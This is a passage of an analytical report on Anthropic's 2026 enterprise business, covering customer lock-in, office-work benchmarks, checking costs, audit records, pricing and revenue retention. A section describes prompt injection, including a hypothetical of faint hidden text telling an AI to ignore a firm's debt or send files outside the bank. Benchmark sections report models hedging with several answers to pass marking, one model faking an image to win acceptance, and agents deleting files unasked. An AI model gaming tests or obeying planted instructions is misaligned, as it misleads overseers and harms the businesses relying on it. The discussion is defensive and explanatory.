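| $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| None | Nothing | $10 million |

If the company moves everything to a competitor after the first year, it still owes Anthropic $20 million. The minimum also discourages it from moving individual tasks. Until the company has used $12.5 million of Claude at standard prices, each extra task costs it nothing, so moving a task to even a very cheap competitor can't save it money.

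Contracts seem to protect few of Anthropic's sales. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. Many customers will keep buying without a contract, but Anthropic cannot require them to.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, which probably makes it easier for those customers to leave. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other developers' models, so a customer may already have the account and billing arrangements it needs to try one. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue between January and September, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Companies that large are likely to have the engineers to build their own software to route requests between models.

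### Why customers might stay anyway

Customers that are free to leave may still stay. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic the highest score for revenue quality among five leading AI developers, partly because contracts bind business customers, while consumer apps depend on habit to keep users. The October filing weakened that argument, because Anthropic also depends on habit to keep many of its business customers.

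Habit can still be powerful. Employees learn which requests Claude handles well, and managers write company rules into skills. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on Claude and a competitor offers the same service for $800,000. Moving might involve these costs:

| One-off cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing 30 plugins, 20 hours each at $100 an hour | $60,000 |
| Security review of the new supplier | $50,000 |
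| Two hours' training for 500 employees at $100 an hour | $100,000 |
| Total | $210,000 |

The bank would need just over a year to recover the money. Spataro told Kahn in March that a "new king of the hill" appeared at least every 60 days. If so, the bank would be foolish to move its whole business each time the leader changed.

But the bank does most of this work only once. After it has approved two suppliers and tested its plugins with both, it can send each task to whichever is cheaper or better at the time. A company that buys a product like Copilot Cowork gets both suppliers in one subscription and can leave much of the work to Microsoft.

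Security approval also helps Microsoft more than Anthropic. Many companies approved Microsoft's cloud years ago, and GeekWire reports that Copilot Cowork records its actions for auditors by default. Anthropic's audit logs still don't fully cover Excel and PowerPoint.

Microsoft wants to keep its customers whichever AI models they use. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, told customers that "you shouldn't have to pick just one" AI developer, then promoted Work IQ, the part of Copilot that finds relevant information in a company's emails, meetings and files. A company that relies on Work IQ can change models easily but would find it hard to leave Microsoft. Anthropic would like a similar hold on its customers, but in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes lists becoming that deeply embedded among the hurdles it still has to clear.

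A better model is the strongest reason to stay with Anthropic directly. Mollick worried that Copilot Cowork might use older or weaker models without telling the user, as he said Copilot already did. By November Microsoft was adding new models, including Claude Fable 5.2, soon after their release and letting users choose among them. Auto still chooses for users who don't, and it takes cost into account. A lawyer reviewing an important contract may reasonably prefer to pay Anthropic and know which model they are using.

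### How common using several models is

The Information reported in April that more AI apps and agents were using several models. OpenRouter, a start-up that helps programmers choose between models, was close to a $1.3 billion valuation. Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026) adds that Meta and Microsoft, both important Anthropic customers, used more of their own AI tools in the second half of the year.

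Most of this evidence concerns technology companies, which have the skills to compare models and save a lot by doing so. There is much less evidence of switching among other kinds of companies, such as an insurer that uses Cowork in its finance department.

Anthropic's customers have reason to examine their spending. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

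Customer counts can fail to show this kind of switching. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1 for each of 100 tasks, then sends the 60 easiest to a model that charges 20 cents. Its total bill falls from $100 to $52, and Anthropic's revenue from it falls from $100 to $40, but it still counts as one customer.

### Prices, switching and growth

If the sceptics are right, Anthropic should have to cut prices as competitors match its models, and this had partly happened by the autumn. In July Constellation Research reported that cheaper models from SpaceXAI and Meta were putting pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, after customers complained about their bills, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contract discounts and the price cuts that came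 with new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Falling prices would not by themselves show that Anthropic was losing its advantage, because prices can also fall when a model becomes cheaper to run. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that customers will instead face higher prices, because investors will want Anthropic to stop subsidising usage. If Anthropic can charge more and keep its customers, the sceptics are wrong about how easily those customers can leave.

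Growth should also slow, and it did. Nolan reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising about 144% in the second. The price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Without them, revenue would have been $600 million higher and growth about 52%, assuming customers had used Claude just as much.

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that sales barely grew between July and September. Quarterly sales could still have risen from $11.6 billion to $17 billion because monthly sales grew so quickly in the spring. For example, monthly sales of $2.9 billion, $3.8 billion and $4.9 billion would produce the second-quarter total. Sales of $5.5 billion, $5.7 billion and $5.8 billion would produce the third-quarter total, with growth of only about 5% from July to September. Anthropic did not publish monthly figures, so Blodget's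 estimate depends on his assumptions about the spring.

A slowdown does not prove that customers switched to competitors. Very fast growth becomes harder to sustain as a company gets larger, and some customers may have cut their AI budgets. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that AI spending by the heaviest users among more than 85,000 American businesses peaked in July.

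Mowshowitz puts much of the blame on Anthropic's models. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, worried about data retention with Fable, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. A recovery would not refute the sceptics, because customers who return for an improved Claude could leave again when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic would have a stronger answer if customers kept spending on Claude while another company's model was clearly better.

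## Whether the agents can be trusted with office work

A bank has little reason to give up FactSet workstations, or to let its analysts work mainly in Claude, unless Claude does the work well enough. This matters most for the replacement view, because agents would have to finish tasks with little help. Under the partnership view, Claude could be useful even if analysts had to correct many of its drafts. GDPval-AA was the only measurement of office work in Anthropic's Series G announcement.

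### How GDPval-AA works

OpenAI released a set of work tasks called GDPval in September 2025. It based them on the work of professionals from 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience, according to its paper *GDPval*. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, uses 220 of the tasks in its own test, GDPval-AA. Each model works alone, with web access and the ability to run programs, and submits files such as spreadsheets or slides.

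An AI judge then looks at two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better ones. By late 2026 the company was sharing this job among three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It turns the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side beats the other:

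chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1606 in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 1462. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) puts Opus 4.6's chance of beating GPT-5.2 at 70%, which corresponds to the 144-point gap.

A judge can prefer one model's valuation to another's even if neither is good enough for a banker to send to a client. If both models subtracted the wrong amount of debt, one of them would still win. The tasks also cover much more than the plugins do. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes a diagram of where a touring band's microphones and speakers should go on stage.

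Opus 4.6 was in first place with 1606 when Anthropic cited the test on 12 February. Five days later Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 passed it with 1633, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. The margin of error was about plus or minus 26 points, so the three were effectively level, which fits the sceptics' argument that competitors can match Claude. Artificial Analysis changed the scale between February and November, so the rise from 1606 to 1866 does not measure progress.

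Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests for AI models, also runs GDPval but reports percentages. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on the public tasks and 75.8% on an extended version with 132 more tasks. The added tasks may be harder, or AI developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tasks. If the second explanation is right, the lower score is the better guide to unfamiliar work.

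### Tests closer to the plugins

The five tests in the table are closer to what the plugins do, or to finishing a whole job. Most of the late 2026 scores come from Mercor, and the last one comes from Scale Labs, which helps run the Remote Labor Index. Each test has its own scoring method, so percentages are not comparable across rows.

| Test | Models available in February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
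| APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and law | Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 29.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon 84.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 80.1% |
| Harvey LAB: legal documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.1% | Gemini 4 Argon 27.4% |
| RedlineBench: contract negotiation | Test not yet released | Grok 4.7 49.5% |
| APEX-Accounting: accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | No score | Gemini 4 Argon 71.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 70.4% |
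| Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork 4.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% |

APEX-Agents is the closest to the finance plugins. To build it, Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Each project produced an average of 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that a model could complete only by using those files. In one short example, the model has to take a share price from a valuation and earnings from a company's accounts, then divide one by the other. Sixteen tasks involve comparing similar companies, as in the Larkfield example, and thirty involve reviewing contracts.

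A task has about four marking criteria on average, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. In January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4%. Most tasks asked only for a written answer. On the 58 that required a file, Opus 4.5 scored 5 percentage points lower, which matters because a banker usually needs the spreadsheet.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and reported a score of 33.5%, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*. Google's comparison, which EvoLink (2026) reproduces, put Opus 4.6 at 29.8%. Opus 4.6 scored higher on GDPval-AA, with 1606 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1317. On those ratings, judges would prefer Opus 4.6's work about 84% of the time. Presentation may explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis praised the professional look of Opus 4.6's documents, and a well-designed slide can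 win a comparison even if one of its figures would fail a marking criterion.

Scores on APEX-Agents then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 led with 43.5% in July, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. But that month Mercor also found that some models were giving several answers to questions that had only one, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls "scattergunning". In the Larkfield example, a model could report that the owners' share was worth $640 million using the median or $780 million using the average. The original marking checked only whether the right answer was there, so the model would pass.

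In September Mercor began telling models to commit to one answer and stopped giving marks for hedged ones. It also cut the test to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, so that each task had a single right answer. These changes raised scores overall, and Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6%. Claude's rise from about 30% in February to 80% in November is therefore partly due to the change in the test, although scores improved rapidly both before and after the revision.

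Bennett and colleagues also found that models often failed to look for a firm's own conventions, which Mercor had placed in emails and other files. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of attempts. A plugin could help, because a bank can write a convention such as "use the median" into a skill so that Claude does not have to find it in an old email.

Consulting had the lowest top score in January, at 22.7%, but by September banking had the lowest. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* shows top scores of 55.7% for banking, about 68% for law and about 67% for consulting. This matters for Anthropic because half of its February plugins were for finance.

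### Legal work and whole projects

The law tasks in APEX-Agents are fairly short. Harvey, the legal AI start-up, has a harder test, in which models must produce finished memos and marked-up contracts in 24 areas of law. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the February model, completed 0.1% of the tasks and the later Claude Opus 4.8 completed 9.4%.

Strict marking explains much of why the scores are low. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which each task has between 44 and 90 criteria. A memo gets no credit in the main score if it misses one criterion or contains a serious invention, such as a quotation that is not in the source document. Mercor's low scores probably reflect a similar rule. A partner at a law firm would correct a memo with one omission and use it. So when a model scores 27.4%, some of the other 72.6% of its documents may still be useful,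 but a lawyer would have to read every document.

RedlineBench tests work closer to that of Anthropic's January legal plugin, which reviewed contracts. It covers three negotiations over service contracts, each with four rounds of changes. Each model's score is its average over the rounds, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, so partly correct work earns some credit. Even so, the best model scored just under half. Anthropic's original advice that licensed attorneys should check everything still looks right.

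The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 complete, real freelance projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work by comparing it with what the paid professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025).

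The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 4.17% for Opus 4.6, or ten projects out of 240. Opus 5.5 later managed 51. The testers ran Opus 4.6 inside Claude Cowork, which makes this one of the few independent measurements of the product itself. But many of the projects involve design, video or architecture, so a low score is weak evidence about whether Claude can review a contract.

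Part of that rise may come from a better setup. By the summer the testers were running Claude in Claude Code with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. They also let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, nearly five times what the median client paid. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limit above what most projects would need.

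The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people had accepted 8.3%. GPT-5.5 once faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge had to open the underlying 3D model to notice. This is a reason to trust GDPval-AA's rankings more than claims that the winning work was good. AI judges do better with narrow questions. On APEX-Agents, the judge decides whether an answer meets one specific criterion, and in January it agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time.

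*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks like these are too well defined for a high score to show that AI could do a whole profession. A banker also has to find out what a client wants, which a test task has usually settled already. The tests also make some things harder for Claude. A model taking APEX-Agents cannot ask for clarification, whereas the comps skill in Cowork has Claude ask who will read the valuation before starting work on it.

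These scores measure models, or Cowork as a whole, rather than any of the 24 February plugins. In its trial of Claude for human resources, AIHR tested a product closer to the plugins, but the trial was a small demonstration without a score. A bank could learn more by giving a plugin fifty old valuation requests and comparing the results with what its analysts produced at the time.

### Why small errors add up

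Suppose that valuing Larkfield takes 20 steps, from choosing similar companies to putting the result on a slide, that Claude gets each step right 97% of the time, and that one mistake spoils the valuation. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct valuation is 0.97^20, or 54%. The table also shows a 55-step task because the median number of criteria in Artificial Analysis' version of the legal test is 55.

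| Chance of getting each step right | All 20 right | All 55 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 6% |
| 97% | 54% | 19% |
| 99% | 82% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

The same arithmetic shows how scores can rise so fast. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate on each step from about 94% to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 30% to 80%. The arithmetic also suggests that Claude will struggle with work lasting weeks, because one early mistake can affect everything after it. A test can miss this problem if it removes errors between tasks. Artificial Analysis has a test built from projects lasting several weeks that may do this, by giving every model the same corrected files before the later tasks.

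Real mistakes are less random than the example assumes. Vidgen and colleagues had each model attempt every task eight times, and Opus 4.5 passed 18.4% of its attempts. If those passes had been spread randomly across the tasks, it would have passed about 80% of the tasks at least once and almost none of them every time. Instead, it passed 34.0% at least once and 8.8% every time, which leaves about 25% that it passed only sometimes and 66% that it never passed.

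This is better for a bank than if success were random, because the bank can find out which tasks Claude does reliably and use it for those. The 25 tasks that Claude gets right only some of the time are dangerous, because a successful trial run does not show that the next run will succeed. Newer models are more consistent. In September GPT-6 Astra got 56.3% of the revised tasks right on all four attempts, the highest share of any model Bennett and colleagues tested.

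### What checking costs

Suppose an analyst costs $100 an hour and needs two hours to value a company by hand, so each valuation costs $200. A draft from Claude costs $5. The analyst checks every draft and does the valuation by hand if the draft is wrong.

| Drafts that are right | Time to check | Draft and check | Redoing the wrong ones | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 minutes | $55 | $140 | $195 |
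| 80% | 30 minutes | $55 | $40 | $95 |
| 80% | 90 minutes | $155 | $40 | $195 |

At a 30% success rate, roughly what Opus 4.6 scored on APEX-Agents in February, the bank saves almost nothing. At 80%, it halves its cost, but only if checking is quick. An analyst who has to reopen every source spends almost as long as before, so the visible formulas and written reasons in the comps skill are useful. The bank could also save more than the table suggests if the analyst fixes one wrong figure instead of starting again.

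The table assumes that the analyst catches every mistake. If 80% of the drafts are right and the analyst misses one mistake in ten, two valuations in every hundred go out wrong. If those mistakes cost the bank $10,000 each on average, they would add $200 to the average cost of a valuation, more than the whole saving. Analysts working by hand make mistakes too, so the bank should compare the two error rates before attributing that cost to Claude. People may also check less carefully once most drafts are right.

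Early users seem to have understood this. When Cowork left preview in April, Anthropic reported that staff in finance, legal and other departments were mostly using Claude for tasks around their core work, such as project updates, presentations and background research, rather than for the core work itself. A mistake in a project update is usually easy to correct.

Agents can do things nobody requested, as well as give wrong answers. In the January APEX-Agents runs, models deleted files without being told to in 36 of 30,720 attempts, or about one in 850, and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic had warned of this danger when it launched Cowork, so the result is reassuring, though nobody in the test was trying to mislead the model.

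### Hidden instructions in documents

An agent receives its user's request and the contents of a document as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a file, email or web page that the agent is likely to read. Larkfield's owners, for example, could send the bank a company profile containing an instruction for any AI system to ignore some of the company's debt, in text too faint for the analyst to see. In a more serious attack, someone could try to make Claude send confidential files outside the bank.

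The same trick can work on an ordinary chatbot, but the chatbot can usually do less damage. Claude in Cowork may have access to a folder of client documents, an email account and a customer database at once. The finance plugins are exposed because they start from other people's documents.

Anthropic has trained its models to resist such instructions and added classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of an attack. It still tells business customers that the risk is "non-zero". A bank cannot judge the size of the risk from that phrase, which could mean one successful attack in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic also advises users not to give Cowork access to files with sensitive information. That advice is sensible for personal tasks such as sorting holiday receipts, but most of a private banker's files contain sensitive information.

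The more useful changes limit what Claude can do after an attack succeeds. Since April, administrators have been able to block particular actions in a connector, for instance letting Claude read a customer database but not change it. By November, Cowork also required users, by default, to give a connector new permission for each task before it could make changes. Code that Claude runs on an employee's computer stays inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer with its own operating system.

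These limits have gaps. A company can restrict which internet addresses Claude's code may contact, but this does not cover web searches, web page fetches or connectors, which an administrator has to control separately. Even when Claude is blocked from changing a database, it can still read the data and put a false figure in a report.

Cowork has a mode that approves many actions automatically, and Anthropic was making it the default for new tasks on the Team plan in late 2026. Most new tasks on the Enterprise plan still started with manual approval. An employee who has clicked "allow" forty times in a morning is unlikely to read the next request closely, so manual approval also has risks. But a company that works with strangers' documents has good reason to have an administrator turn the automatic mode off.

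### What a bank can reconstruct afterwards

Suppose a client complains in 2029 that a wealth management firm gave her bad advice in 2026. The firm has to show what it recommended and why. If Claude prepared the recommendation, the firm will want a record of the adviser's request, the files and market data Claude used, the draft, and the name of the person who approved it. Investment advisers in the United States generally have to keep records of their advice for five years. A firm that cannot produce them may be in trouble with its regulator even if the advice was good.

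In February, the OpenTelemetry records showed usage, costs and the tools Claude had used. In April, Anthropic announced expanded records that covered each use of a tool or connector, the files Claude had read or changed, the skills it had used, and whether a person or the software had approved each action. A firm using Cowork in February therefore probably could not get all of these details. For example, it might have known that Claude had opened a spreadsheet program, but not which client's spreadsheet it had read.

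The April records described Claude's actions but did not preserve the whole conversation. By November, Enterprise administrators could also retrieve Cowork conversations through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company's own software collect records from Claude. The API covered work on employees' computers and in Anthropic's cloud. With both kinds of record, the wealth manager could match the adviser's request to the files Claude had opened.

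Several weaknesses remained in late 2026:

- When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it stores the conversation there, outside Anthropic's normal rules on how long to keep data. Administrators cannot manage or delete these conversations centrally.
- For companies that have turned on its settings for health data, Anthropic says the Compliance API returns only the latest 30 days of this local work. A bank should find out whether the same limit applies to it.
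- Anthropic warns that the OpenTelemetry records do not "replace audit logging for compliance purposes".
- As before, the audit logs leave out the Excel and PowerPoint add-ins, where a banker is likely to finish a valuation.

A large bank can work around most of this. It can send the OpenTelemetry records to its own storage as they arrive, collect the conversations every week, and save each finished document in the system it already uses for client files. It needs engineers to set this up and someone to check that the collection is working, because a missed conversation may not be recoverable three months later.

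A small wealth manager on the Team plan is worse off. It gets the OpenTelemetry records, but Anthropic describes retrieving local conversations as something Enterprise administrators can do. The firm could keep Cowork away from client advice and use it for marketing and scheduling. Otherwise its advisers would have to save each request and draft by hand, which would use up some of the time Claude had saved them.

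## What Anthropic sold to businesses next, and who bought it

Anthropic added several of these controls in April, when it ended Cowork's preview and opened the product to every paid plan on Mac and Windows. The February launch had mostly expanded the tasks Claude could do. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic also changed how companies manage and pay for Claude, and who helps them install it.

### Cowork's general release

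In February, administrators could choose which plugins employees received. From April, Enterprise administrators could also decide which groups of employees could use Cowork, set a spending limit for each group, and see which skills and connectors people were using. Companies could import the groups from their existing login system.

The spending limits addressed a common complaint about unexpected bills. Much of Claude's price depends on use, so a company may not know how much its employees have used until the bill arrives. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the interviewer recalls companies protesting that they had gone "from like zero to $10 million". The analyst Harrison Rolfes suggests that Anthropic charge for each task instead. A manager can budget for 200 contract reviews at $5 each more easily than for an unknown amount of computing.

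A spending limit caps the bill, but it does not help a manager predict what a task will cost. Suppose a finance team of 40 people has a limit of $3,000 a month. If three analysts use $2,400 of it on valuations in the first week, the other 37 have about $16 each for the rest of the month.

Anthropic reported in April that the "vast majority" of Cowork use came from outside engineering teams, so the product was reaching the people it was made for. Anthropic named three customers. The software company Zapier had used Cowork to find what was slowing its engineers down. Jamf, another software company, had used it to turn its performance review into a 45-minute guided self-evaluation, and the venture capital firm Airtree used it to prepare for board meetings. Companies like these tend to try new software early, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a bank or an insurer would adopt Cowork.

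### Ten finance agents and a services venture

Five of the February plugins were for finance, but they mostly helped people who advise on deals or choose investments. The ten agents that Anthropic released on 5 May, the day FactSet's shares fell again, also covered accounting. One reconciles a general ledger, checking that a company's main accounts agree with its bank statements and other records. Anthropic was now selling to insurers as well as banks.

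The agents also took on larger pieces of work. A February plugin gave Claude a set of skills for a department, and a banker might use it to ask for a valuation and then a slide. With an agent built to draft pitches, the banker can ask for the whole pitch. That saves more time if it works, but Claude completes more steps before anyone looks at the result, so a mistake is more likely to spoil it.

Anthropic also formed a services venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The February plugins were files that customers had to adapt themselves, with some help from Claude. A services company sells the time of people who do that work. This addresses the problem Anthropic's head of economics described in February, that agents fail if nobody writes down how a company does a job.

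The many companies that Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman own are obvious first customers for the venture. Sales to them would bring in revenue but would be weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies unconnected to the venture's owners.

Consulting firms do similar work. According to Sacra, Anthropic committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to training, technical support and joint marketing for a network of partners. PwC uses Claude itself and includes it in projects for clients. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, though access alone doesn't show how many use it. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has a $200 million multi-year partnership with Anthropic that includes joint sales to customers.

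### Agents that do not need a seat

A Cowork plugin normally starts work when an employee asks for something. Claude Managed Agents, a beta product, lets companies build agents into their own systems. Anthropic supplies the computers and software that run an agent, and the customer chooses the model, instructions, tools and permissions. For example, an insurer could build an agent that reads each new claim as it arrives, without anyone opening Claude.

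The prices below, from Sacra, show how this differs from selling seats. "Usage" means the text Claude reads and writes. Anthropic charges for it by the token, a fragment averaging about three-quarters of a word.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Team, standard seat | $20 a month if billed yearly, $25 if monthly |
| Team, premium seat with more use included | $100 a month if billed yearly, $125 if monthly |
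| Enterprise, self-service | From $20 a seat each month, plus all usage |
| Managed Agents | $0.08 for each hour an agent is active, plus all usage |

An agent running nonstop for 30 days would cost about $58 in hourly charges. Usage would therefore make up almost all of a busy agent's bill, and that bill would not change if the insurer cut its staff. A software company that charges per seat loses revenue when its customers employ fewer people, but Anthropic could earn more from the same customer if agents took over the work.

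Other releases made Claude more like the products its partners sell. In February, Claude worked inside PowerPoint and had a plugin for critiquing designs. Anthropic has since added Claude Docs and Slides, which let people edit documents and presentations inside Claude, and Claude Design, which makes layouts and prototypes. An analyst could now prepare the Larkfield pitch without opening PowerPoint, although the client may still want a PowerPoint file.

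Anthropic also released a successor to the legal plugin, Claude for Legal, and at least one customer objected. Spellbook, a start-up that sells contract review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. Critics of Anthropic's partnership argument had predicted this. Spellbook alone cannot matter much to Anthropic's revenue, but many other customers also sell products that Anthropic might copy.

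In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, starting with individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. People can now begin with a question and move to a long task in the same conversation. That should bring agents to people who would never have chosen a separate product, but it will also make it harder to measure how much Cowork is used.

Anthropic's longer-term plan is to sell what it calls "Virtual Collaborators", which Rijo describes as AI systems that do complex work alongside people. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic expects them to handle assignments lasting weeks. The company also told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the business using it. For example, if a manufacturer's AI agent accepts a supplier's offer by email, the manufacturer may or may not have a contract.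 Until courts settle such questions, a careful company will probably have a person approve anything that commits it to pay.

### How many customers, and how much they spend

The best evidence of demand is what customers have paid. In its October filing, Anthropic reported how many customers had spent above each of three levels, based on actual revenue over the twelve months to the end of September 2026. Its November amendment repeated these counts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table separates them into bands.

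| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Customers |
|---|---|
| At least $10 million | About 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | About 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million |

The customers in the top three bands brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million brought in roughly $9.2 billion, or $230 each. That is about $19 a month, close to the $20 price of an individual Pro subscription, so most of these customers are presumably individuals or very small businesses.

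These counts are stricter than February's, which annualised customers' recent spending. On the looser measure, the number of million-dollar customers rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April, Futurum reports. Comparing February's 500 with September's stricter count of more than 1,900 therefore understates the growth. Most of the rise between February and April happened before Cowork left preview, so programming is a more likely cause of it than office plugins.

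*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that about half of the Fortune 500 paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. This is much better evidence than the February claim that eight of the ten largest American companies were customers, because it sets a minimum payment. It also means only about 250 of the 11,900 larger customers were in the Fortune 500. The rest were smaller American companies, foreign companies and other organisations.

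Those Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin took such figures as a sign that "we are so early". They could also mean that large companies have tried Claude widely and found few uses worth paying for. Next year's figure will give a better indication of which reading is right.

Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Some outside experts quoted by Fried think much of it came from distillation, in which another developer asks Claude an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If Anthropic stops these customers, it will lose sales that now count as demand for Claude.

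### Retention of about 900%

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending, on average, about nine times as much. In June, before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook had estimated retention at 140% to 170%. Rijo found the 900% figure in both the October filing and the November amendment.

If Anthropic calculated the figure from quarterly revenue, customers it already had in the third quarter of 2025 provided about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion it earned a year later. New customers would have provided only about $4.5 billion, so Anthropic's growth would have come mainly from existing customers using Claude far more.

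An average this high can hide large differences between customers. If ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, and one now spends $8.1 million while the other nine spend the same as before, the group's total rises from $1 million to $9 million, and retention is 900%. The same figure could also include customers who left, as long as others increased their spending enough to make up for the loss.

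The retention figure is also consistent with the slowdown in the third quarter, because it compares spending with a year earlier. A customer that spent $10,000 in September 2025, $85,000 in June 2026 and $90,000 in September 2026 would have a retention of 900%, even though its spending had grown only 6% since June. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that companies use less AI in the summer, which would make the third quarter look weaker than the underlying trend.

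Retention will almost certainly fall. A company whose spending rose from $100,000 to $900,000 would have to spend $8.1 million next year to grow ninefold again. Many customers in the 2025 figures were probably still running trials, and a customer can move from a trial to everyday use only once.

Customers also appear attached to Anthropic's newest models rather than to any particular product. More than 80% of revenue comes from models released within the previous six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). High retention therefore depends on Anthropic continuing to release models that customers want. An ordinary software company can keep most of its customers for a year without a major new product, but Anthropic has not yet had to test whether it could do the same.

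More customers seem willing to commit to future purchases. Sacra reports that contracted sales Anthropic had not yet delivered rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, though the September total is still less than one quarter's revenue. In June, Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, gave Axios a reason for holding back: "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

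### The largest customers and the financial firms

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025, when the top two each accounted for 12% of revenue, according to McEachran. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Fried and Sacra also report the 25% figure.

The top five customers' share of revenue fell during 2026. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. Since the top five's share over all nine months was 25%, it must have been about 29% in the first half. The largest customers were still spending more each quarter, but everyone else's spending was growing faster.

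Even so, the five paid about $8.3 billion in nine months, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each, and Anthropic warned that some large customers' shares of its revenue might rise again. Its dependence on cloud companies for sales has not fallen, as they handled 47% of revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026.

The share of revenue from financial firms is harder to establish. Sacra's account of the filing divides revenue by customer size and by how customers pay, but not by industry. The finance plugins and agents show that Anthropic hoped to sell to banks and insurers, but not how much they bought.

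### Office work and programming

Anthropic's revenue figures do not separate Cowork from Claude Code or from programs that other companies build on Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, usage brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, but Cowork contributes to both. At a large company with an Enterprise plan, an accountant using Cowork and a programmer using Claude Code both have subscription seats and also run up usage charges.

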